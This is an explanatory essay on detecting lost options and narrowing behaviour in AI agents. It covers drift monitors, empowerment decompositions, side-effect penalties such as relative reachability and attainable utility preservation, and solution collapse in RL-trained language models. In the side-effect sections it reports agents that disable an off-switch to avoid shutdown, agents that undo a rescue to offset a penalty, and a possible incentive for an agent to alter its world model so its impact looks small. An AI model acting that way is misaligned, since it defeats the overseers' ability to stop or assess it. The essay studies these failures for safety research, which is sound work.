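A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a real change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which looks for the point where a generated text starts to go wrong, measures false alarms by the average run length, the mean number of normal readings before a false alarm. A run length of 100 corresponds to a 1% chance of a false alarm per reading. A team that tracks one measure weekly should therefore expect a false alarm about every 100 weeks, but a team that tracks 20 independent measures should expect one about every five weeks.

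The right threshold depends on the noise. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a guarantee for sums of log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better each reading fits the fallen level than the normal one. If the threshold on that scale is η, the average run length is at least e^η, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to η. If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, multiplying the sum in bits by the expected fall and dividing by the variance converts it to this scale.

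With a standard deviation of 0.1 bits, the threshold of 0.8 becomes 16, and the guaranteed run length is almost nine million readings. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold becomes 4 and the guaranteed length is only 55 readings, though the actual length is about 340. In either case, a sudden fall to 2.8 takes roughly eight readings to detect, because each reading adds 0.1 to the sum on average. The evaluator should therefore estimate the noise first, by measuring an unchanged checkpoint many times.

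Slow declines are harder to catch. If the measure drops by 0.01 bits a week from 3.0, with no noise, the sum stays at zero for ten weeks and the alarm goes off in week 23, when the reading is 2.77. If the evaluator instead resets the target each week to the average of the previous four readings, each new reading is 0.025 below the target, which is less than the slack, so the alarm never goes off, even if the measure falls to zero. The target should come from a fixed reference period and change only when someone decides to change it.

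A reference period doesn't help if the decline has already begun. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested several drift monitors, including cumulative sums, on language models with long histories. With thresholds chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate, the best configuration detected 6.7% of the changes in one test, barely better than chance. In a second test, the dialogues meant to be stable and define normal behaviour deteriorated from the first turn. One monitor also started up too slowly to raise an alarm before turn 40, although the first planned change came at turn 34. For a model in training, taking the reference readings from the checkpoint saved before training starts guards against including an early decline in the reference.

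An alarm indicates that the series has changed but does not identify the cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in a deployed system the prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools or the users' feedback may have changed, and further tests are needed to find out which.

### Following two measures together

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title as the term for a failure in which a measure keeps its normal value and no second signal reveals the problem. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) gives the example of a recommendation system whose output became repetitive while its accuracy scores stayed healthy. Nobody was monitoring variety, and the problem went unnoticed for one to two weeks. Pandey gives no measurements from that system but simulates a similar collapse over five weeks, with 100 outputs per week.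 The last column of the table converts the published entropies into effective numbers.

| Week | Categories | Accuracy | Normalised entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.965 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.87 | 0.979 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.87 | 0.900 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.86 | 0.973 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.867 | 2.6 |

Accuracy barely moves, because the simulation holds it between 0.86 and 0.88. Normalised entropy is higher in week 4, with 8 categories, than in week 1, with 20, although Pandey treats it as an early warning. The normalisation divides each week's entropy by the maximum for that week's number of categories, which removes most of the loss the measure is supposed to reveal. Dividing by the maximum for a fixed list of categories would avoid this. The effective number, calculated from the same data, falls by more than half in week 3.

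There is still little published evidence on variety in deployed agents. Bajaj cites Pandey's simulated figures as empirical data. *Agent Drift* (2026) also reports simulated results, in which a combined stability score for multi-agent systems fell below its limit after a median of 73 interactions. These simulations can show that a monitor would detect a certain pattern, but not how often the pattern occurs in deployed agents.

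Better evidence comes from agents in training. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) split the variety of an agent's written reasoning into two parts. One is the variety among responses to the same input, which developers commonly monitor. The other is the mutual information between the input and the reasoning, which measures how much the reasoning depends on the input.

The variety of an agent's replies to a given request and the mutual information between requests and replies can move in opposite directions. For example, an assistant might receive four equally common kinds of request and have two suitable replies unique to each, which it uses equally often. Its variety for a given request is then 1 bit, and its mutual information is 2 bits. If it later picks at random from four stock replies whatever the request, its variety for a given request rises to 2 bits and its mutual information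 drops to zero. A monitor that tracked only variety would record this change as an improvement.

Wang and colleagues saw this pattern, which they call template collapse, when they trained small language models on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles and mathematics. To estimate the mutual information, they calculate the probability the model assigns to each piece of reasoning after every prompt in the batch, then record how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. In the training runs they plot, this score fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different training settings, their best measure of mutual information had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. That correlation is too weak to forecast a run's final success rate, but an early fall in the score is a good reason to inspect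 the agent.

Their score has two of the scale problems described above. Random guessing would pick the true prompt 12.5% of the time in a batch of 8 and 1.6% of the time in a batch of 64, so the batch size must stay fixed. The model in training also does the scoring, which avoids the need for a second model, but the scale can shift as training proceeds. Rescoring saved reasoning with one frozen model would show how much of a fall in the score comes from changes in the scorer.

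The two measures in a pair should be able to fail independently. Coverage and a count of filled cells would be a poor pair, because coverage is just the count divided by a constant. A better pair is a rarefied count of what the agent does on ordinary probes and a test of how many listed behaviours it can produce when asked. If success rates are also changing, at least one of the measures should not rise merely because more answers are correct. When the two disagree, the evaluator should read some raw outputs before trusting either.

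## Telling a narrower agent from a changed environment

A hospital tests its delivery robot every week. One week the robot's effective empowerment, which measures how much its behaviour controls where it ends up, is 1.5 bits instead of the usual 3.2. The engineers first rule out a shift in the measurement, like the one caused by moving a hypervolume's reference point. That leaves five possible causes, each with its own test.

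| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy narrowed | After an update, the robot always takes the same lift | Run the old and new controllers in the old building |
| The environment changed by itself | Builders closed a corridor | Run the old controller in the old and new buildings |
| The agent's own acts closed options | The robot jammed a trolley in a doorway | Compare the building with how it would be if the robot had done nothing |
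| The agent came to visit different states | Staff now send the robot mostly to a wing with narrow corridors | Recalculate the average using the old mix of places |
| The agent's knowledge changed | The robot lost the file that lists which doors are unlocked | Restore the file and change nothing else |

Several of these causes may apply at once. A narrower policy isn't always worse, since training may have removed only mistakes, such as a language model's wrong answers. Testing the agent in the old building requires a simulation or a restored copy of it, which is easier to arrange for a software agent than for a robot.

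### Swapping agents and environments

The engineers have kept the old controller and have simulations of the building from before and after the corridor closed. They test both controllers in both simulations, with the same probes and the same number of runs. Here are the (invented) results in bits.

| | Old building | New building |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| New controller | 2.9 | 1.5 |

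The total fall is 1.7 bits. The part that the controller accounts for depends on which change one considers first. If the controller changes first, it accounts for 0.3 bits (from 3.2 to 2.9) and the building for the remaining 1.4. If the building changes first, it accounts for 0.8 bits and the controller for 0.9. Averaging over both orders gives

controller: (0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6 bits

building: (1.4 + 0.8)/2 = 1.1 bits

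The interaction is the part of the change that appears only when both changes are present:

1.5 − 2.9 − 2.4 + 3.2 = −0.6 bits

The two changes would remove 0.3 and 0.8 bits separately, or 1.1 in total, but together they remove 1.7. Perhaps the old controller used several routes around the closed corridor and the new one uses only one. That would hardly matter in the old building, where the robot seldom needed a detour. A team that tests a new agent only in a familiar environment can therefore miss much of what the agent has lost.

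The method comes from the social sciences. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa divided the difference between two populations' rates, such as death rates, into a part due to their composition and a part due to the rates within each group. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder applied a similar decomposition to wage gaps in 1973. Averaging over the possible orders gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game.

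With two factors, the average splits the interaction equally between them, a convention that can mislead someone choosing a repair. Restoring the old controller alone would raise the score from 1.5 to 2.4 bits, a gain of 0.9, and reopening the corridor alone would raise it to 2.9, a gain of 1.4, but the averages are 0.6 and 1.1. In another case, the score might be 3 bits with the old controller in the old building and 1 bit in each of the other three combinations. The average would assign one bit of the loss to each factor, although neither repair would help without the other. Evaluators should therefore publish all four scores.

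The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose an agent can bring about eight outcomes, and two separate changes each halve that number, so that both together leave two. In bits, the four scores are 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the interaction is zero. As counts of outcomes, they are 8, 4, 4 and 2, and the interaction is 2. The interaction is also the least precise result. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.1 bits, the standard error is 0.1 bits for each of the two averages and 0.2 bits for the interaction.

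The old controller may also score low in the new building because it has never encountered one like it, and it might do better after a week's practice. The same applies to a language model that is given a renamed tool for the first time. But practice would change the old agent, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how much practice each agent gets and report the rule.

Each added factor doubles the number of combinations to test. If the engineers also want to swap the robot's file of unlocked doors, they need eight combinations instead of four, and five factors would take 32. The robot's jammed trolley is also a problem because it is now part of the new building, so engineers using this test would attribute its effects to the building even though the robot put it there.

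### The same policy in different places

An average can fall even if the agent behaves exactly as before in every place. Suppose the entropy of the robot's next move is 2 bits in open halls, where it can go in many directions, and 0.5 bits in corridors. If 80% of its visits are to open halls, the average is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7 bits

If only 40% are, the average is

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1 bits

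The policy hasn't changed, but the average has dropped by more than a third because staff have sent the robot to different places. To detect this, the evaluator can calculate the entropy for each kind of place and average the results, weighted by the old mix of visits. Here that gives 1.7 bits both before and after.

Kitagawa's method separates the two effects when the behaviour and the mix both change. Suppose the entropy in open halls has also dropped, from 2 bits to 1.6. The new average is 0.94 bits, a fall of 0.76. The share of visits to halls has fallen by 0.4, and halls exceed corridors by 1.3 bits on average over the two periods, so the change of mix accounts for 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52 bits. The change in behaviour accounts for the other 0.24 bits, which is the 0.4-bit drop in halls multiplied by their average share of visits, 0.6.

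The robot's own choices can also change the mix. Suppose each trip begins at a junction, where the robot used to turn towards the open halls 80% of the time and now does so 40% of the time. That choice has become less predictable, and its entropy has risen from 0.72 to 0.97 bits. The robot's behaviour in the halls and corridors hasn't changed. If the trips are equally long and the junction is left out, the average still falls from 1.7 to 1.1 bits. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the policy had narrowed, although it hasn't narrowed anywhere.

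The accuracy of this correction depends on the categories it uses. If the robot now visits mainly the most cluttered of the open halls, the entropy for halls will fall, and the drop will look like a change of behaviour. If the new agent never visits a place, the evaluator has to start it there to get the data needed to calculate its entropy.

### Relative reachability

To find out which options the robot closed itself, an evaluator needs a baseline state to compare with the present one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) presents a measure for such comparisons. The paper uses it as a training penalty to discourage an agent from needless damage, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. The measure can also help to determine whether the robot or a change in its environment caused a loss of options.

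The measure starts with the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = the highest average of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. If γ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching y. Relative reachability then compares the present state s with the baseline b:

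d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. Because of the maximum, only losses count, so an agent can't make up for a lost state by gaining a new one.

A state here describes the whole world, not just the agent's position. Suppose the five-by-five grid also contains two vases, which the agent can break from any cell but can't mend. The 25 cells and four possible conditions of the vases give 100 states. The agent can reach all of them while both vases are intact, 50 after breaking one vase, and 25 after breaking both. With γ at 1 and the intact vases as the baseline, the measure is 0.5 after one vase is broken and 0.75 after both are.

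A simpler measure, unreachability, measures only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the first vase breaks, so an agent trained with it has no reason to spare the second. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box permanently into a corner, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the side. The agent can't restore the exact original arrangement after either push, so unreachability is the same for both, and agents trained with it pushed the box into the corner. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

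Relative reachability also distinguishes permanent losses from temporary ones. On the plain grid, walking from the centre to a corner scores 0 when γ is 1 and about 0.02 when γ is 0.99. If the grid also has a pit with no exit, stepping into it makes 25 of the 26 states unreachable and scores 0.96.

It can also detect losses that empowerment misses. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that destroys one object and puts another in its place. The agent may still be able to reach as many states as before, so its empowerment could stay the same even though it can no longer reach some of the original states.

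### Three baselines and the behaviour they encourage

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. To test it, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a person, who eats it. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But the sushi is uneaten in the starting state, so an agent trained with this baseline is penalised when the person eats. The agents took the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference.

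The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The sushi gets eaten in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. This baseline has a different fault, which appeared in a second grid where a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. In the baseline the vase breaks, so states with a broken vase take more steps to reach once the agent has saved it. With γ below 1, this produces a penalty at every later step. The agents therefore saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting. Offsetting disappeared when γ was 1, because an agent that can still put the vase back hasn't lost access to any states.

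The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing. The agent is then penalized for saving the vase only once, when it rescues it, and can't recover the penalty by putting the vase back. But comparing the current state directly with the baseline would miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes the breakage. The penalty is therefore based on comparing two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing from then on, one starting from the current state and the other from the baseline.

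The table shows the results for relative reachability with γ at 0.99.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt | Box in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish away | Saves the vase | Pushes the box to the side |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back | Pushes the box to the side |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase | Pushes the box to the side |

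These results, averaged over 20 runs, show what can go wrong with each baseline more convincingly than they show that stepwise inaction works. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the agent's performance on a hidden score that already counted the side effects. A designer who doesn't know the side effects in advance can't tune the penalty this way. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than such grids, because it compares all pairs of states.

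Two years later, some of the same researchers recommended running the baseline from the start of the episode instead of using the stepwise baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why with an agent that has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. If the baseline instead starts with the agent at home and the vase intact, the agent avoids a penalty by closing the door.

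This means accepting some offsetting, since an agent that closes a door it opened is offsetting. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that an incentive to undo recent changes may be desirable, but that reversing old ones could be harmful because other people may have made decisions that depend on them. The distinction seems sensible, though someone still has to decide how old a change can be before the agent should no longer undo it.

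Measuring an agent without training it on the result creates none of these incentives, but the choice of baseline still determines which losses count as the agent's. Suppose the hospital robot could reach 20 rooms at the start of the month and can reach 15 now. In a simulation where it stays in its charging bay all month, it can reach 17 rooms at the end, including all 15 it can reach now. The starting-state baseline gives a loss of five rooms. The inaction baseline shows that three of those would have become unreachable anyway and attributes the other two to the robot's actions. Stepwise comparisons could then identify the action responsible, such as leaving the trolley in the doorway.

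This attribution also depends on a convention. If one of the three rooms lies behind both the closed corridor and the jammed doorway, the inaction baseline assigns its loss entirely to the builders. But reopening the corridor would not make that room reachable until someone also moved the trolley.

### Attainable utility preservation

A related approach, attainable utility preservation (AUP), measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the penalty for action a in state s as

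penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect for goal i after the action. They divide the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiply it by a constant λ, and subtract the result from the reward for the agent's actual task. If doing nothing would leave two goals with values of 10 and 5, and an action changes these to 7 and 8, the penalty is 3 + 3 = 6. Dividing by 15 gives 0.4. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the action costs 0.27 units of reward.

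Relative reachability is roughly the special case of AUP in which each goal is to reach one particular state and only losses count. AUP works with any set of goals and needs far fewer. The researchers usually drew 30 at random, and in some tests five were enough to prevent the side effect. They argue that random goals work because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go along with the ability to achieve others.

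The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown gains the ability to pursue almost every goal, compared with one that is switched off. Turner and colleagues tested this in a grid where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Four other grids tested whether the agent would push a crate irreversibly into a corner, bump into a person, undo its rescue of a vase, or interfere with a moving pallet.

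| Method | Failed tests |
|---|---|
| No penalty | Pushes a crate into a corner, bumps into a person, disables the off-switch |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Disables the off-switch, puts a rescued vase back on the belt |
| AUP with the starting-state baseline | Disables the off-switch, stops a pallet on its way to a person |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | Puts the rescued vase back on the belt |
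| AUP counting only losses | Disables the off-switch |
| AUP with the stepwise baseline | None |

The version in the last row used a perfect model to look up to nine steps ahead. Another version compared only the immediate effects of acting and doing nothing, and its agent disabled the off-switch. This happened because the agent could still disable the switch one step later, so waiting hardly changed what it could attain. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The advantage in the table therefore seems to come from those two choices, not from arbitrary goals.

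The two teams' off-switch results partly disagree. In a revised version of the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues confirmed that with the inaction baseline, penalising all changes stopped the agent from disabling the switch, while penalising only losses did not. With the starting-state baseline, every penalty they tried stopped the agent from disabling it, but AUP with that baseline failed in Turner and colleagues' test. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalising gains can prevent an agent from making useful changes.

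To detect lost options, it is better to record gains and losses separately. In the numerical example, the average value of the two goals is 7.5 before and after the action, so a measure such as POWER would not change. The AUP penalty shows that something has changed but not in which direction. Separate records would show a loss of 3 on one goal and a gain of 3 on the other. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by replacing the Qᵢ with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the agent operates, instead of fixing it in advance.

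### What "doing nothing" leaves undefined

Both approaches depend on knowing what would happen if the agent did nothing, but "doing nothing" can mean several things. In their 2017 work on low-impact AI, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein took it to mean that nobody ever switches the agent on. Most experiments use an action that has no effect, but many real agents have no such action. For a language model, Naiff and Goel suggest an empty reply.

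These definitions can give different baselines. If nobody had ever switched the delivery robot on, nurses would have carried the medicines. If the robot stopped in the middle of a ward with the medicines on board, patients would miss their doses until someone noticed. The evaluator therefore has to specify where the agent is when it stops, what it is holding, and whether people know it has stopped and respond.

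Doing nothing can also be an agent's worst option. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which would crash at almost any moment if the driver stopped steering. If the baseline is a crash, an agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill adds nothing to the damage. They suggest a baseline such as following the road, but point out that this is hard to define without referring to the task. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) also notes that inaction isn't always safe.

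Krakovna and colleagues reply in the 2020 paper that a baseline represents what happens by default and need not be safe. They argue that if the default leads to a bad outcome, the agent didn't cause it. That argument works for a sushi dish that someone was going to eat anyway. It is less convincing for the car, because the agent accepted control before the bend, and the car would crash only because the agent let go. Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy to future work.

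Someone also has to predict what would have happened without the agent's actions. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent would calculate this baseline with its own model of the world, which is always imperfect and changes as the agent learns. The agent might also have an incentive to alter the model so that its impact appears small. An evaluator should therefore calculate the baseline with a separate simulator. If the simulator includes chance events, the evaluator should run it many times both with and without the agent's actions, because a single run can't separate bad luck from the agent's influence.

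### Potential and effective empowerment as a diagnosis

An evaluator can also narrow down the cause of a fall by comparing potential empowerment, which doesn't depend on the agent's habits, with effective empowerment from the same starting states.

| Potential | Effective | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Falls | The agent makes less use of what its situation allows |
| Falls | Falls | The situation allows less, and the agent may have narrowed as well |
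| Falls | Unchanged | The situation has lost options that the agent wasn't using |

The case in the last row would be easy to miss in ordinary monitoring. On the five-by-five grid, an obstacle to the west of the centre lowers the two-step potential figure from 3.70 bits to 3.46, but for an agent that always moves east twice, the effective figure is zero with or without the obstacle.

A low effective figure does not show that an agent has lost an ability. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, borrow an example from Daniel Polani, who helped introduce empowerment. A footballer with the ball has much potential control over where it goes. In front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves only one sensible choice, so the player's actual control, in this sense, is small. To distinguish a preference from an inability, an evaluator can ask the agent for a different outcome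 and see whether it succeeds.

The diagnosis depends on a good estimate of potential empowerment, which is hard to get outside small grids. SEE estimates it from an agent's learned skills. Ji and colleagues describe such skills as a probe of a state and interpret potential empowerment as the radius of the region of futures open to the agent. If the skills don't reach the edge of that region, the estimate will be too small.

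Suppose a robot stands in a hall with 16 exits, so its potential empowerment over exits is 4 bits. An early training run produces skills for all 16, and the estimate is correct. After a change to the training software, a second run produces skills for only four exits, and the estimate drops to 2 bits. An engineer who mistakes this estimate for the potential empowerment will conclude that 12 exits have closed, even though the hall is the same and the training failed.

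In experiments with SEE, agents learned different skills when the training procedure changed but the environment stayed the same. SEE normally starts each skill from a state just reached by a second policy, which is meant to seek out the most empowered states. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies separately, the agents still learned meaningful skills from their initial position, but the second policy no longer took the simulated ant to the centre of its arena, or the gripper reliably to the cubes. In Craftax-Classic, agents unlocked far fewer achievements when the researchers applied one term of the skill reward in full from the start of training instead of introducing it gradually.

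An evaluator can guard against this error by testing several sets of skills from the same state, including old skills, newly trained ones and behaviours an engineer wrote by hand. If any set yields a sound estimate of 4 bits, the hall still offers at least 4 bits, even if the new skills achieve less. Low estimates from every set don't prove that exits have closed, since all the sets may be poor. To prove that, the evaluator needs an upper limit on the robot's potential empowerment. If an inspection finds that only four exits are unlocked, its potential empowerment over exits can't exceed 2 bits, and the cause lies in the building.

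### When the agent's knowledge changes

An agent may lose control because it no longer knows which action leads where, even if its surroundings and policy haven't changed. Wilson and colleagues illustrate the effect of knowledge with a T-maze, in which an agent can go left, go right or visit a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The cue shows which arm has the cheese. An agent that enters an arm stays there and keeps receiving the cheese or the shock.

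The researchers calculated the agent's potential empowerment over its next observation, based on what it believes each action will lead to.

| Situation | What the agent expects | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right each give cheese or a shock with equal probability, while the cue gives a sign | 1 |
| In either arm | Every action gives the same result as before | 0 |
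| After seeing the cue | Left, right and the cue give three different results | log₂ 3 = 1.58 |

At the start, the agent has three actions, but going left and going right give the same odds, so only two are distinguishable. The sign lets the agent tell left from right, which raises its empowerment by 0.58 bits without changing the maze. Wilson and colleagues call empowerment subjective when it is based on the agent's beliefs and objective when it is based on the environment's true probabilities. An observer who knows where the cheese is would calculate 1.58 bits from the start, since each action has a definite and different result. In the terms used for the locked and unlocked doors, choosing the cheese is available from the start but executable only once the agent knows where the cheese is.

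By the same calculation, erasing the agent's memory of the sign lowers its subjective empowerment from 1.58 bits to 1. A language-model agent might have a similar drop when a long conversation pushes an important message out of its memory. To test for this, the evaluator restores the missing information, keeps the agent, the environment and the starting state the same, and measures again. If the score recovers, the loss of knowledge was the cause. The hospital's engineers could run this test by giving the robot back its file of unlocked doors.

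The study is a calculation on a hand-built model, not an experiment with a trained AI system, and the researchers set the agent's beliefs about the maze themselves. They describe scores of 0, 1 and 1.58 bits as signs of low, intermediate and high agency. That reading is doubtful because the same agent in the same maze can have all three scores within two steps, so the scores depend on the agent's situation as well as on the agent.

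Even this simple result depends on how one describes an observation. The standard version of the maze in the software package pymdp combines the agent's position, the reward and the cue into 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to different observations, if only because the agent ends up in a different place, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has seen the cue. Wilson and colleagues built a smaller version to avoid this, and they advise pymdp users to measure empowerment only over the relevant part of the observation. An evaluator who included the robot's position in every observation could likewise miss the loss of its file.

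False knowledge is harder to detect. Suppose the sign is wrong and points to the arm with the shock. The agent still expects a different result from each action, so its subjective empowerment is 1.58 bits. Its objective empowerment in that arrangement of the maze is also 1.58 bits, because each action does have a different result. The evaluator can't tell from either figure that the agent will walk into the shock when it wants the cheese. To find out, the evaluator has to ask the agent to fetch the cheese and record what it brings back.

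## Loss of solution variety in language models trained by reinforcement learning

A robot's options may shrink because its building has changed. When a language model trains on a fixed set of problems with an automatic checker, the problems and the rules for a correct answer stay the same, so a crossed test of old and new environments is unnecessary. If the model's correct answers become less varied, either its policy has narrowed or the measurement has shifted.

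### Training with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or code with tests. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the model as an agent whose state is the prompt plus the text so far. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, so the environment is deterministic. Every environment term in the formula for a trajectory's probability is therefore 1, and only the policy's terms can change. In the simplest version, the reward comes at the end and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

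Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. In a variant called Dr. GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus that average. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The four correct answers get the same advantage whether they use four methods or one. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

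### How equal rewards can lead to a single solution

Equal rewards don't in themselves favour one correct answer over another. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that an ideal update, which trades off higher reward against staying close to the current policy, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. Suppose a model answers correctly by method A 30% of the time and by method B 20%, and is wrong otherwise. An ideal update might raise A to 45% and B to 30%, so A would still be one and a half times as common as B.

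Real training steps adjust the model's internal scores instead, and common answers get a bigger push. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, analyse a simplified model in which each solution has its own score z and a probability proportional to eᶻ. On average, a training step raises the score of a correct solution c in proportion to

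π_c · (1 − P)

where π_c is the probability of that solution and P is the probability of any correct answer. In the example, A's score rises by 0.15 for every 0.10 that B's rises. A's lead therefore grows, which makes A still more common in the next group. If this continues for long enough, the solution that started with the highest probability ends up with nearly all of it.

A solution that has become rare is hard to bring back. One with a probability of 1% appears in a group of 16 answers about 15% of the time, and at 0.1% it appears less than 2% of the time. The simplified model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it treats solutions as independent. In a real network, solutions share the same parameters, so reinforcing A may also make B more likely.

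Huang and colleagues describe another cause, which can reduce variety even when no solution starts with a lead. Suppose a model repeatedly samples its own answers and trains on all of them with equal reward. If two methods each have a probability of 50%, chance might move them to 60% and 40% or to 40% and 60%. Each method's average probability across these two outcomes is still 50%, but the entropy is 0.97 bits in both cases, down from 1 bit. Over many steps, these random changes reduce entropy on average. The proof of this assumes a condition on the shape of the entropy function that real networks may not satisfy. In their experiments, though, entropy fell less when training used techniques that reduce sampling noise, such as comparing each reward with an average.

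### Separating variety from accuracy

Researchers call a steep fall in a model's entropy during training entropy collapse. Some of the fall may simply mean that the model is making fewer mistakes. Huang and colleagues divide the entropy of a model's answers to a problem into three parts:

H = h(P) + P · H_correct + (1 − P) · H_wrong

Here H_correct and H_wrong are the entropies among correct and wrong answers, and h(P) is the entropy of whether an answer is correct, which is at most one bit. In their experiments, H_wrong was usually several times as large as H_correct. If H_wrong is 60 bits and H_correct is 20 bits, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% lowers the total entropy from 45.0 to 28.7 bits, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

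Counting distinct correct answers has the opposite problem, because the count tends to rise with accuracy. If a share q_c of correct answers uses solution mode c, the expected number of different modes among k answers is

distinct@k = Σ [1 − (1 − P·q_c)ᵏ]

d'Aliberti and colleagues propose pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), which is the probability that two correct answers use different modes:

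PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

Suppose a model is right 25% of the time before training and divides its correct answers equally among four modes. After training, it is always right, but it uses one mode 85% of the time and another 15%.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 100% |
| Chance of at least one correct answer in eight | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 1.61 | 1.73 |
| PCMD | 0.75 | 0.26 |
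| Effective number of modes, 1/(1 − PCMD) | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The number of distinct correct answers rises slightly even though the model has stopped using two of its four modes. PCMD shows the loss because it depends only on how the correct answers are divided among the modes.

However, PCMD changes little when a model loses rare modes. If a model uses one mode 90% of the time and ten others 1% of the time each, its PCMD is 0.189. If nine of the rare modes disappear and the model uses the tenth 10% of the time, PCMD falls only to 0.180. An evaluator who cares about unusual solutions should also report distinct@k for a large k. Estimating PCMD for a problem also requires at least two correct answers from the model.

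### The ModeBench experiments

Both measures need a rule for deciding when two correct answers are the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of tasks in which the program that checks an answer also identifies its solution mode. The last column of the table gives the average number of known modes per test problem at the easiest of five levels.

| Domain | Task | Correct answers differ in mode if | Known modes |
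|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Finish colouring a network so that no two linked points match | They give any point a different colour | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | Their calculations differ by more than swapping the two sides of a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | They return a different divisor for any of the numbers | 229 |
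| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The equation passes through different intermediate forms | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | They use different sets of ingredients | 18 |

For example, one Countdown problem asks for 18 from the numbers 3, 6 and 9. The correct answers 3 + 6 + 9 and 9 × 6 ÷ 3 count as different modes. One Python problem uses the numbers 18, 82, 91 and 93. Apart from 1 and the number itself, 18 has four divisors and each of the others has two, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 modes.

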